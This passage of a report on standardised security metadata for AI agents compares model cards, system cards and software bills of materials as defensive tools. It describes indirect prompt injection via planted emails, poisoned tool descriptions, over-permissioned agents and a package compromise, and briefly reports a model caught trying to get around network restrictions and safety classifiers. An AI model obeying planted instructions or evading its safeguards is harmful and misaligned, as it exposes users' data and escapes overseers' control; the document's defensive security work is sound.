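# Standardised security metadata for AI agents

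## AI agents, their vulnerabilities and who needs to know about them

An AI agent is a system that uses one or more language models to plan a task and carry it out through tools, usually with some memory and some freedom to act without asking first. A coding agent edits files and runs tests. An email agent reads an inbox and sends replies. Such agents contain parts from many suppliers, and a flaw in one part can let an outsider steer the whole agent. Security metadata is meant to keep track of these parts and their flaws. For each agent, someone writes a *security record*, a structured, machine-readable file that lists the agent's components, its permissions, how well it has withstood attack and its known flaws. Several groups have proposed formats, but none has become the standard.

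### The parts of an agent and where they come from

Definitions of "agent" vary widely, and the one that best suits a security record treats the agent as a system made of parts. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) defines an agent as a compound system of interconnected elements, at least one of them a language model, that work together towards goals. The paper rejects a definition by behaviour (planning, acting, remembering) because a program trained to play Atari games also does those things but raises quite different security problems. Defining an agent by its parts also makes it possible to record each part separately.

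| Part | What it does | Typical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the situation and chooses the next action | An AI laboratory |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions on role and limits | The agent's developer, often with additions by the deployer |
| Tools | Let the agent search, run code, query a database or pay | The developer or an outside software company |
| MCP servers | Offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol | Anyone who publishes one |
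| Memory | Carries information from one step or session to the next | A database vendor for the software; users and outside documents for the contents |
| Credentials | Log the agent in to other systems | The deployer |
| Orchestration code | Passes text between the model, the memory and the tools | Often an open-source project |

The right-hand column describes the usual case. A large laboratory may supply nearly everything itself, but most often it does not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Unless OpenAI, Anthropic or Google also sells such an agent, its central part, the model, comes from a different company than the seller.

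MCP servers add more suppliers. The Model Context Protocol is a common messaging format between AI applications and outside tools. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Anthropic has named ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that adopted it. According to its specification, the protocol cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, so implementers must do so. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that an agent can call new tools while it is running. A parts list that was complete at release may therefore be incomplete within hours.

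A list of an agent's parts doesn't show how dangerous it is either. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. It compares an internal coding agent that only trusted employees can prompt with a customer-facing agent that reads the open web, email and unchecked documents. An outsider can't easily tell which kind it is dealing with. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to exchange messages, secures the channel between them but verifies nothing about the agents themselves, so one agent cannot confirm who built another or which model it runs.

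### Weakness, vulnerability, risk and incident

A *weakness* is a general kind of flaw. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. An agent has a weakness, for example, if it treats retrieved text as instructions.

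A *vulnerability* is a specific flaw in an identified product or configuration that an attacker can exploit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that could let a project file run an attacker's code. According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a CWE identifier names a type of flaw, while a particular flaw in a particular product receives a CVE identifier once it is public.

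*Risk* depends on the setting as well as the flaw. ND-ISAC, a security information-sharing body, passes on a definition from the US standards institute NIST, in which risk is typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The same flaw, such as one that lets strangers redirect an email agent, is a small risk on a test inbox that receives no outside mail but a large one on a finance director's inbox.

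An *incident* is an event in which harm or unauthorised action actually occurred. Chu's example is the Postmark MCP case, in which an MCP server leaked email through blind copies. The terms are easily confused, and Chu also classes the Copilot flaw as a real-world incident, although "project-file code execution" names a flaw whether or not anyone was harmed by it. Official usage is also loose. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* begins by calling it a weakness, and covers procedures and internal controls as well as code.

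Agents also strain these categories when developers try to fix a flaw. In conventional software, programmers can usually find the faulty lines, change them and test the change. A model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and Hayum and colleagues argue that even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a flaw has gone or that the fix holds in other contexts. A statement such as "fixed in version 2.1" is therefore more trustworthy for the orchestration code than for the model.

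### Injection, poisoned descriptions and excessive permissions

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the agent reads. It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and fetched web pages as text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an email from an unknown sender that leads an agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Chu traces the problem to an inversion of trust. The developer's instructions should rank first, followed by the deployer's, the user's and finally any text found in the environment, but most implementations treat environment text as highly trustworthy. If the agent saves the planted text to its memory, it may also act on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

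Attackers can also reach an agent through a poisoned tool description. Before an agent uses a tool, it reads a short text, written by the tool's publisher, that explains what the tool does. An attacker who controls this text can hide instructions in it, and Chu notes that the agent cannot distinguish a server that supplies such a description from a legitimate one. Persuasive wording is a cruder way to manipulate agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A security record therefore needs more than a tool's name and code version if its publisher can rewrite the description without changing either.

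Excessive permissions are a flaw in an agent's setup, and they determine how much damage any attack can do. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In its hypothetical procurement case, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. The Frontier Model Forum relays a rule of thumb for avoiding the worst of this, which is that an agent should not combine the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The malicious email described above works only if the agent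 has all three.

### Three readers with different questions

Developers, deployers and security teams all need information about these flaws, but they need it at different moments. (One company may play all three parts. The official documents also vary in their terms: the Frontier Model Forum's "developers" are mainly the makers of models, and the Australian Signals Directorate calls deployers "operators".)

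Developers build the agent or one of its parts, and need to learn of flaws in the parts they took from others. They cannot count on finding these flaws themselves. The Frontier Model Forum observes that agents may inherit weaknesses from their tools that the AI developer does not know about. Developers need an exact list of the parts in each release, and vulnerability notices that use the same names for those parts.

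A deployer has to decide whether to run the agent and, if so, with which data, tools and limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access. To follow that advice, a deployer needs to know what access the agent requires and which parts of that access can be switched off. Some of the relevant facts concern the deployer's own setup. Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that make up an agent's security profile, including the security of its input channels, its isolation from sensitive systems, the reversibility of its actions and the points at which a human must approve. A developer cannot fill those in for a customer it doesn't know, so a useful record has to leave room for the deployer to complete it.

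The security team mostly needs information quickly. In March 2026 an attacker got malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects software to models from different suppliers, onto PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March and named a security scanner in the project's own build process as the likely origin. The clean-up took longer, and on 25 March LiteLLM was adding scripts, contributed by outsiders, to find the bad versions in build pipelines. A team with dozens of agents had to find out which of them had installed a bad version, and knowing which ones used LiteLLM was not enough. Customers running the official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs), for example, were not affected, because that image fixes its dependencies at chosen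 versions.

### What makes metadata standardised

Four properties of the metadata let software do the team's search. Each field has a type, such as a version number or a yes/no value, so that programs receive the kind of value they are written to handle. The permitted terms come from a shared vocabulary, so that one supplier doesn't write "send email" where another writes "mail access". Each product and flaw has an identifier that stays the same across databases. The whole record is in a machine-readable format such as JSON, a common way to write named values in a text file.

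The LiteLLM case shows the difference these make. The company's notice reads: "The compromised PyPI packages were litellm==1.82.7 and litellm==1.82.8." As a warning to people it is excellent. A program that monitors hundreds of suppliers would have to work out from the wording that these two versions are the bad ones, on a page that also lists verified safe versions. The entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, holds the same fact in fields. These are the ones that matter from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026):

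| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Ecosystem | PyPI |
| Package identifier | pkg:pypi/litellm |
| Introduced | 1.82.7 |
| Last affected | 1.82.8 |

A program can search each agent's inventory for the package identifier and test whether the installed version *v* satisfies 1.82.7 ≤ *v* ≤ 1.82.8. If it does, the program can raise an alert or stop the agent. The Docker exception needs no separate rule, since an image with a version outside that range does not match. GitLab's advisory database also lists the weakness class, CWE-506 (embedded malicious code), and the remedy, a return to version 1.82.6.

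All of this assumes that the inventory exists and is correct. LiteLLM is also the easy case because it is an ordinary package with numbered releases. Public package lists don't include a company's private system prompt or the text of a tool description. Nichols and colleagues note that even assigning a version to a whole agent is harder than for ordinary software, because small changes to its parts can greatly alter its behaviour.

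### The call for an agent bill of materials

The report by Nichols and colleagues came out of a workshop that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, held with the research organisation RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It was published in June 2025 without formal peer review and invited informal comment. Among other things, it proposes an agent bill of materials as an extension of model cards and software bills of materials (SBOMs). Model cards are short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits, and SBOMs are machine-readable lists of a program's components. The report classes the agent bill of materials as an engineering need, while other items on its list are open problems or research needs. On that view, most of the ideas already exist and need to be put into practice.

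They offered no schema. What they asked was that designers state which security goal each piece of data would advance, and they gave examples of such goals:

- vulnerability management
- data or model provenance (where it came from)
- authorisation of permissions
- verification of compliance
- audits of configuration and guardrails

Prototype schemas were to follow, and Chu has since released one with a validator and 12 unit tests. Such tests can check whether the format behaves as designed, but not whether these records help a security team find a compromised agent sooner. Government advice still relies on the older SBOM format. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, published almost a year after the workshop report, refers buyers of agents to existing US documents on SBOMs.

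The workshop's question is a good test for any proposed field, because fields are easy to add but take work to keep accurate. Another useful test is which of the three readers would act differently after reading the field. A field that gives only the model family is of little use for vulnerability management. Nearly all of the indexed agents use models from three families, so a warning about one family would flag a large share of them, whether or not they were affected. The exact model version could narrow the search. A field recording that the agent can send email outside the organisation is much more useful, because a deployer can restrict that permission and so block the forwarding attack. A free-text box headed "security measures" is not useful, because software cannot match it against anything and a deployer cannot use it to compare two suppliers.

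## What model cards and system cards contribute

Nichols and colleagues wanted their agent bill of materials to extend two existing kinds of document. One of them, the model card, came from fairness research, and its inventors were concerned with biased models rather than attackers. Several of its reporting practices still suit a security record, but its format, a short text for people to read, is much less suitable.

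### The model card of 2019

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a document of one or two pages with it. (They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, hence the usual date.) Commercial face recognition systems had turned out to make more errors on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only once the systems were in use. Buyers could hardly have known, because the documentation, where any existed, held very little about performance. The proposed card has nine sections:

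- model details, such as the developer, version, licence and a contact address
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

In the quantitative section, developers break their results down by group and condition instead of giving one average. The paper's first sample card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. One of the measures it reports is the false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), where FP is the number of faces wrongly labelled as smiling and TP is the number correctly labelled as smiling. The rate was much higher for older men than for other groups. The card also reports results for combinations of age and sex, because a model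 can do well on each factor separately and badly on a combination.

An agent's developer has an even better reason to break results down by condition, because an attacker can choose the conditions. Suppose an agent resists 99% of injection attempts hidden in code files and 80% of those hidden in web pages. The average is 89.5% if the test has equal numbers of each, but an attacker who knows about the difference will use web pages.

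Other parts of the model card would need little change for agents. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". An agent's card could list inboxes that accept mail from strangers as out of scope, and a deployer could act on that. A model card also states test conditions, such as the dataset, the preprocessing and the threshold for turning a score into a decision. For an attack test, the equivalents are the attacker's methods, the number of attempts and the active safeguards.

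The version field comes closest to vulnerability management. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it partly so that readers could match known bugs to model versions. Their second sample card compares versions 1 and 5 of a program that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better, so a card for one would mislead users of the other. They concluded that developers should update the card with each release.

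Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading claims, because a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes one model, but a product also includes prompts, filters and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. Meta has published 22 system cards for systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model, and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose.

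A document's name does not reliably indicate its contents. Google calls its main documents model cards, and Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its own document for Claude Opus 4.6. The "Agent Cards" that *We Have All the Cards* (2026) examines are different documents, which agents use to find and select other agents over the Agent2Agent protocol. Most documents called system cards still focus on a model, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found agent-specific system cards for only four of its 30 agents.

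Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what the better cards contain. It is a PDF of about 193 pages, with a chapter on agentic safety that covers prompt injection and the malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. The injection results are reported separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. This is the kind of breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues asked for, but by type of task rather than by group of people. According to the introduction, the results are for the final version of the model with its safeguards on unless otherwise stated, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught the model trying to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

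All of this is useful to deployers, but it is easy to miss. The injection section begins on page 71. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), found the result the most exciting thing about the model but admitted that it was "a bit buried in the system card".

Comparing suppliers is harder still because their cards report different measures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives injection benchmark scores but doesn't separate them by type of task, and Google claims in its Gemini 3 card that the model has more resistance than earlier models but doesn't publish absolute rates. A deployer choosing between the three companies would have a breakdown from one, a benchmark score from another and a comparison with older models from the third, with no way to convert between them.

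Anthropic's Transparency Hub moves towards a fixed format by giving each model a summary table with standard headings. In the table for Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, the "Benchmarked Capabilities" entry only refers the reader to section 8 of the system card, and the "Acceptable Uses" entry only to the usage policy, both of which are prose.

### The hazard-aware system card

*Blueprints of Trust*, by five authors from the software company Red Hat, is the most direct attempt to turn the system card into a security document. It begins with the shortcomings of published cards. Their sections, measures and risk categories differ between companies, and most are PDFs or web pages that software cannot easily read. They contain little about where the training data came from and leave out most of what surrounds the model, including caches, data connectors, access controls, patch levels and logging.

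The last omission probably matters most for agents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Its risk often depends less on the underlying model than on who may read the document database and how much the connectors can reach. If such an assistant leaks data, the cause may be a cache that kept an answer too long, and a model card would not help trace it.

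Their proposed replacement is the Hazard-Aware System Card, which has three essential parts and some optional ones.

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| System blueprint | Architecture and data flows; the models used, with version numbers; links to AI bills of materials and data provenance; intent and scope |
| Hazard analysis | A log of possible harms found before release; the probability of each, given an input; the safeguards against each |
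| Incident response and remediation | The security flaws and safety hazards fixed in this version, by identifier |
| Optional | The inference engine (the software that runs the model); the agentic architecture; the hosting platform; open-source components |

The division between essential and optional fields looks wrong for an agent. A developer could fill in every essential field without describing the agentic architecture, which determines which tools the model can call, or listing open-source components such as the compromised LiteLLM package. These fields are optional so that companies can disclose more over time without exposing trade secrets. That is understandable for a chatbot, but for an agent it leaves the deployer's security team with very little to search.

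A security flaw still gets a CVE identifier. A *safety hazard*, which the paper defines as unexpected behaviour outside the system's intent and scope, gets an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifier with the year and a running number, such as ASH-2025-0023. Developers would track the status of each hazard in a companion format called HeX, modelled on VEX, in which suppliers state whether a known vulnerability affects their product.

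Until a central body exists, each developer would issue its own ASH numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, but prefer it to having no numbers. Overlaps would cause more trouble for programs than for people, because if two companies use the same number for different hazards, software that matches on the number alone will raise false alarms.

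Agents also make the two kinds harder to tell apart. When a planted email makes an agent forward private messages, the agent acts outside its intended scope, which fits the definition of a hazard, but an attacker has also stolen data. The paper lists protection against prompt injection under security, so a CVE identifier seems the better fit, though a developer could defend either choice.

The strongest idea in the paper is that a card should be updated across releases to record what the developer has fixed. Its example is an imaginary health chatbot at version 1.2. Users find they can get dangerous medical advice from it by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the hazard the number ASH-2025-0142, engineers make a separate safety-checking model more sensitive to such questions and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt, and the company publishes version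 1.3 of the card. The new changelog entry contains the date, the hazard number, a summary of the change and the sections of the card it affects. The previous entry remains below it and records that version 1.2 only reduced delays and changed no safety component.

A deployer could learn a good deal from that history, but the entry gives less than a vulnerability notice should. It doesn't give the first affected version, which the OSV record for LiteLLM does, so a deployer still on version 1.0 has to guess whether it is affected. It includes no result from repeating the attack after the fix, so "strengthened guardrails" could mean that the trick now fails every time or only one time in three. Its link to the incident report is internal, and a customer couldn't open it.

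Under the proposal, the developer's build system would generate the card to keep it current. Each stage of the build contributes data, and a script merges the data with a template to produce a file for programs and a web page for people. A deployer's software could then block a release whose card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard with no mitigation status. So far the only support for this is the imaginary chatbot and some proof-of-concept code. Nobody has yet shown that such a card helps a real organisation respond faster.

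### Why prose cards fail as vulnerability metadata

The first problem is that developers write most of a card before release, and many vulnerabilities come to light afterwards. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major updates to the model, and that version numbering is improvised or missing.

Some developers do revise their cards, but for other purposes. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with entries that standardise the capitalisation of footnotes and lower one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. An entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowers a web-browsing score from 74.72% to 74.01%, because a better check for cheating found nine more solutions that shouldn't have counted. Publishing such corrections is good practice, but they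 concern the accuracy of the report, whereas a security team needs to know about changes to the product.

Cards also do not cover the software around the model, including anything the deployer adds. Even a perfectly maintained model card would have been little help in finding the bad LiteLLM versions.

Inconsistent section names also make it hard for programs to match information across model cards. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, together with the documentation of five leading models. They counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, and evaluation information under 52. A program that searches for "Intended Use" will therefore miss many sections on the same subject. Hugging Face cards begin with a small block of structured metadata, but the safety information is often in the text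 below it. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their documentation as JSON with a core of 20 to 30 fields.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, came to a similar view by trying to use such documents. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, they combined the contents of model and data cards into one long questionnaire and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models while applying it to their laboratory's own AI platform. Many answers required information that the publisher had never released or that nobody could verify. They recommended replacing open-ended prose with structured files, giving developers and deployers separate sets of questions, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. The last change is small but very useful, because a blank cell could mean that the developer found no problem,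 didn't look or won't tell.

### What typed fields lose

Prose has one advantage over fixed fields, because it can include qualifications nobody planned for. Reports on Claude Opus 5 gave a success rate of zero for browser injection attacks, but The Decoder pointed out that this holds only with a protective feature called Auto Mode switched on, and that the rate is 3.7% without it. A field containing "0%" would mislead deployers who run the model without Auto Mode.

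That caveat is easy to turn into data, since the record can hold two rates with the state of the safeguards beside each. Other caveats are harder to encode. The smile detector's card notes that other people had judged the age and sex of those in the photographs by appearance, and no general-purpose schema would have had a field for that. A sensible schema would have typed fields for the conditions that recur in every test, and would attach to each result a short note and a link to the passage in the card. Nathanson and colleagues suggest something similar, with a source, a confidence level and notes beside each answer. Software can filter on the typed values, and a person can read the note and the linked passage before making a decision that depends on them.

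### How completely developers fill in the cards

A card can only add to a security record what its author wrote down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool turns a model's page into a structured record and scores the record for completeness.

| Item | Share of records |
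|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |

On average, the records contained 19.51% of the model-card information that the tool looks for. The overall score was much higher, at 54.31 out of 100, partly because 20 of those points come from fields such as the file format and serial number, which every record had. No model scored below 46.6, so a model with a nearly empty card can still get a middling score.

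The zero for intended use probably means that the tool fails to recognise the text, not that developers never write it. Mamirov and colleagues found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of their 100 cards, and it would be odd if developers described those but never the intended uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their figures are best read as a measure of what a program can currently extract from the cards, which matters more for a security record than what developers wrote.

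Studies that interpret the text of model cards differently find safety information in more of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the statements were often general, such as "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure or description of when the model fails. The amount of safety documentation did not vary with popularity, so a deployer can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

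Much of the apparent coverage is also leftover template text. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) counted 64,116 cards with a section on risks and found nothing substantive in about 85% of them. In 52,983 cases, the card's author had left the default placeholder text in place. A program that checks only whether the section exists would pass all of these cards.

### What to take and what to add

| Take from cards | Add for a security record |
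|---|---|
| Intended and out-of-scope use | The agent's permissions, in terms that software can check |
| Results broken down by condition, with the test set-up | Standard names for tasks, attacks and safeguards |
| Version number and changelog | Versions of tools, prompts and packages; the first and last version each flaw affects |
| Known limits | An identifier and current status for each known flaw, with a test result after the fix |
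| Caveats in prose | A link from each typed value to the passage that qualifies it |
| Contact address | A security contact, and separate fields for the deployer to complete |
| An honest statement that something is missing | Distinct values for "not tested", "not disclosed" and "none found" |

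## What software bills of materials contribute

The software bill of materials (SBOM), the other document that Nichols and colleagues wanted to extend, is closer to a security record than a model card is. Software generates and reads it, and one of its main uses is to find vulnerable components. But it was designed for ordinary programs, and several parts of an agent fit into it badly or not at all.

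### How an SBOM works

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a vulnerability called Log4Shell in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text, such as a false user name. Organisations around the world had to find out which of their systems contained Log4j, and many struggled because the library usually came as part of another product.

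Suppose a company runs a payroll program that includes a reporting library, which in turn includes Log4j. The company bought only the payroll program and may never have heard of the other two. An SBOM from the payroll supplier would have contained an entry like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Package URL | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
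| CPE | cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1:\*:\*:\*:\*:\*:\*:\* |
| Hash | A short code computed from the file's contents |
| Included in | The reporting library |

The components' "included in" entries form a dependency graph. A program can start at log4j-core and follow the links upwards until it reaches something the company runs, in this case the payroll program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, states that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to a new vulnerability than those without. It gives no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible.

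Names alone are unreliable for this search because one supplier may write "Log4j" and another "Apache Log4j 2". The package URL avoids the problem by specifying the repository (Maven, for Java), the publisher and the exact package. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme whose official dictionary is kept by NIST, can be less precise. For example, Log4Shell affected log4j-core but not its companion package log4j-api. The two packages have different package URLs, but the CPE name covers Log4j as a whole, so a search by CPE could flag a program that contains only log4j-api. CISA advises authors to include every identifier they have.

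If someone alters a file but keeps its name and version, the hash no longer matches. This would matter if an attacker replaced a model's weights on a download site, because the model's name would look the same.

### The 2026 minimum elements

In July 2021, five months before Log4Shell, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a baseline for what an SBOM should contain. CISA and its partners replaced it on 29 July 2026, increasing the number of data fields from seven to 17.

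| | Already in the 2021 baseline | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About each component | Name, version, producer (formerly "supplier"), identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |
| About the SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

"Generation context" is the stage at which the author produced the SBOM, such as before, during or after the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program). The components can differ between these stages. The change from "supplier" to "producer" was meant to end confusion between companies that make software and those that only distribute it.

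Alongside the fields, the agencies set out six practices, which cover corrections to the data, coverage, delivery, unknown information, the frequency of new SBOMs and machine-readable formats. Coverage changed the most. CISA explains that the 2021 baseline required information only on top-level dependencies because the tools of the time couldn't handle more. In the payroll example, the SBOM would have had to list the reporting library but not the Log4j inside it. An SBOM should now include every component, even the dependencies of dependencies. A company whose SBOMs don't list Log4j should therefore be able to conclude that a flaw in Log4j doesn't affect it.

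The rule on unknown information also changed. Authors should now state whether they do not know a missing value or are withholding it. Nathanson and colleagues had asked for much the same in AI documentation.

The agencies say that the minimum elements apply to AI software, but they add no elements for it. Some of the general rules would let the developer of an agent leave out a good deal:

- An SBOM may exclude files that are not code. It may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files, but nothing obliges a developer to list the system prompt or the tool descriptions.
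- A dependency is a component that another component needs in order to operate. An agent can usually operate without any particular optional tool, so a developer could argue that such tools are not dependencies.
- If the author has no access to a component's file, the hash is "unknown". This will be normal for an agent that calls a model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers.

CISA and its partners recognise a related problem with cloud software, which changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both sender and recipient. Most hosted models that agents use have the same problem.

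### Models and datasets in SPDX and CycloneDX

The minimum elements leave the choice of file format open. The two widely used formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The 2026 update dropped a third option, Software Identification tags, because few people used them for SBOMs.

SPDX groups its fields into "profiles", each for one subject. In version 3.0, the entry for a model has the type "ai_AIPackage". The AI profile covers the model's architecture and parameters, its training data and methods, its performance and what it needs to run. A separate dataset profile covers where the data came from, how people collected and processed it, its quality and its licence.
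Searching an SPDX file for the word "agent" may turn up entries that aren't AI agents, because OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* uses "Agent" for whoever or whatever an element came from. In SPDX's sample entry for a text classifier, the "agent" that created the record has the name "ai-team".

The newest version, 3.1, exists only as a release candidate. SPDX (2026) released it for testing on 26 January and warned that some features might change. As of September, the project's news page showed no later release of the specification. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists five new profiles (safety, service, hardware, supply chain and operations) and an increase from 59 to 76 relationship types. Bennet co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles. Her overview lists no new fields for system prompts, tool descriptions or an agent's permissions, and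 it puts agentic AI security use cases on the roadmap for the second release candidate. The service profile may help somewhat before then. It covers cloud services that ordinary package lists miss, and hosted models and remote MCP servers are services of that kind.

The current version of CycloneDX is 1.7, dated 10 December 2025 in the *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025) from Ecma International, the standards body that ratifies the format. CycloneDX represents a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a structured model card attached, and a dataset as a component of type "data". *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the SBOM-scoring tool sbomqs, puts training techniques in the card's "model parameters", but allows details of how the developer created the model to go either in the card or in a general list of properties. A developer could also use that list for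 the hash of a system prompt, but another company's software would not be set up to look for it there.

CycloneDX 2.0 is the first release of either format with announced fields for what an agent is allowed to do. The project expects to release it in autumn 2026 and anticipates Ecma's approval in December. A record will be able to state which actions the agent may take, which tools it may call and where a human must approve, alongside what the agent actually did. The announcement presents these fields as new, so a developer using version 1.7 has no agreed place to put this information. The announcement does not mention system prompts.

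### The G7's list for AI systems

Both formats can hold far more about AI than any developer is likely to provide, so someone has to decide which fields to expect. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group attempted this in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published it on 12 May 2026 jointly with cybersecurity agencies from the other six G7 countries, in collaboration with the European Commission. The document sets out seven clusters of voluntary elements, which supplement those for an ordinary SBOM.

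| Cluster | Number of elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's author, version, signature, format, tool, date and generation context; dependency relationships |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version, date and components; data flow; data usage; inputs and outputs; intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash and its algorithm, properties, inputs and outputs, training, licence, external references |
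| Datasets | 10 | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, dependencies, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware bill of materials |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, compliance, policy information, vulnerability referencing |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics; operational performance |

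These add up to 50. Friedman and Leiserson, whose criticism comes below, count 48 but don't show how. Leaving out one of the two-element clusters would give 48.

CISA's 2026 list already has all ten elements of the metadata cluster. Seven of the 13 model elements are also CISA's ordinary component fields, applied to a model. CISA wants a single producer for each component, while the G7 group allows several for a model, because different companies may have trained and fine-tuned it. This difference could cause errors in a matching program. The model description can include the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, a security team can use the lineage to find the fine-tuned versions that may have inherited it.

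The system-level cluster is the most useful one for agents. Under "data flow", the group's examples include the interfaces of outside services, the protocols that agents use to communicate with each other, and traffic to and from the web. A developer who fills this in carefully would reveal whether an agent reads web pages and sends data to an outside service, which are two of the three conditions in the "lethal trifecta". But a developer can also answer with a link to a description, and if that description is a diagram, a program can't do much with it.

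The dataset cluster covers data from the model's whole life cycle, including how they were collected and labelled and whether they contain personal information. For most deployers of an agent, this is less urgent than knowing what the agent will read once it is deployed. The performance cluster combines a general element for security benchmarks with measures such as uptime and response time, which have little to do with finding vulnerabilities.

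The boundary between the system-level and infrastructure clusters is unclear. The system-level cluster covers "all software dependencies and frameworks", but the infrastructure cluster's examples also include third-party libraries and frameworks. One developer might list LiteLLM in the first cluster and another in the second, so a security team looking for the bad versions would have to search both.

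### The security cluster

The security cluster has only four elements, and they differ greatly in how much a program can do with them.

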